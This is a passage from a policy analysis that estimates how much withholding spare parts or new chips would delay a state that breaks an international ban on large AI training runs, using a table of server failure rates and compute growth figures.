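| 2% of servers a month, none repaired | 96% | 84% | 9.9 months |
| 5% of servers a month, none repaired | 92% | 64% | 12.0 months |

At a failure rate of 4 percent a year, denying parts would delay a nine-month run by about four days. Even in the table's worst case, the delay would be only three months, and a modest stock of parts would remove much of it. If other governments took two months to detect the violation and agree on a ban, the delay would be even shorter.

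Denying spare parts and servicing would hinder a violator even less if it only wanted to run a finished model. Each copy of a model needs a few servers at most, so a fault in one copy's servers doesn't stop the other copies. Losing a tenth of the GPUs would mean running about a tenth fewer copies.

Refusing to sell new chips has a much larger effect than withholding parts for old ones. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, so a violator limited to its existing cluster would soon fall behind. If its forbidden project needed ten times the computing power it had, a ban on new chips could block the project for years. If the project needed only the existing cluster, other governments would have to either persuade the violator to stop or act against the cluster itself.
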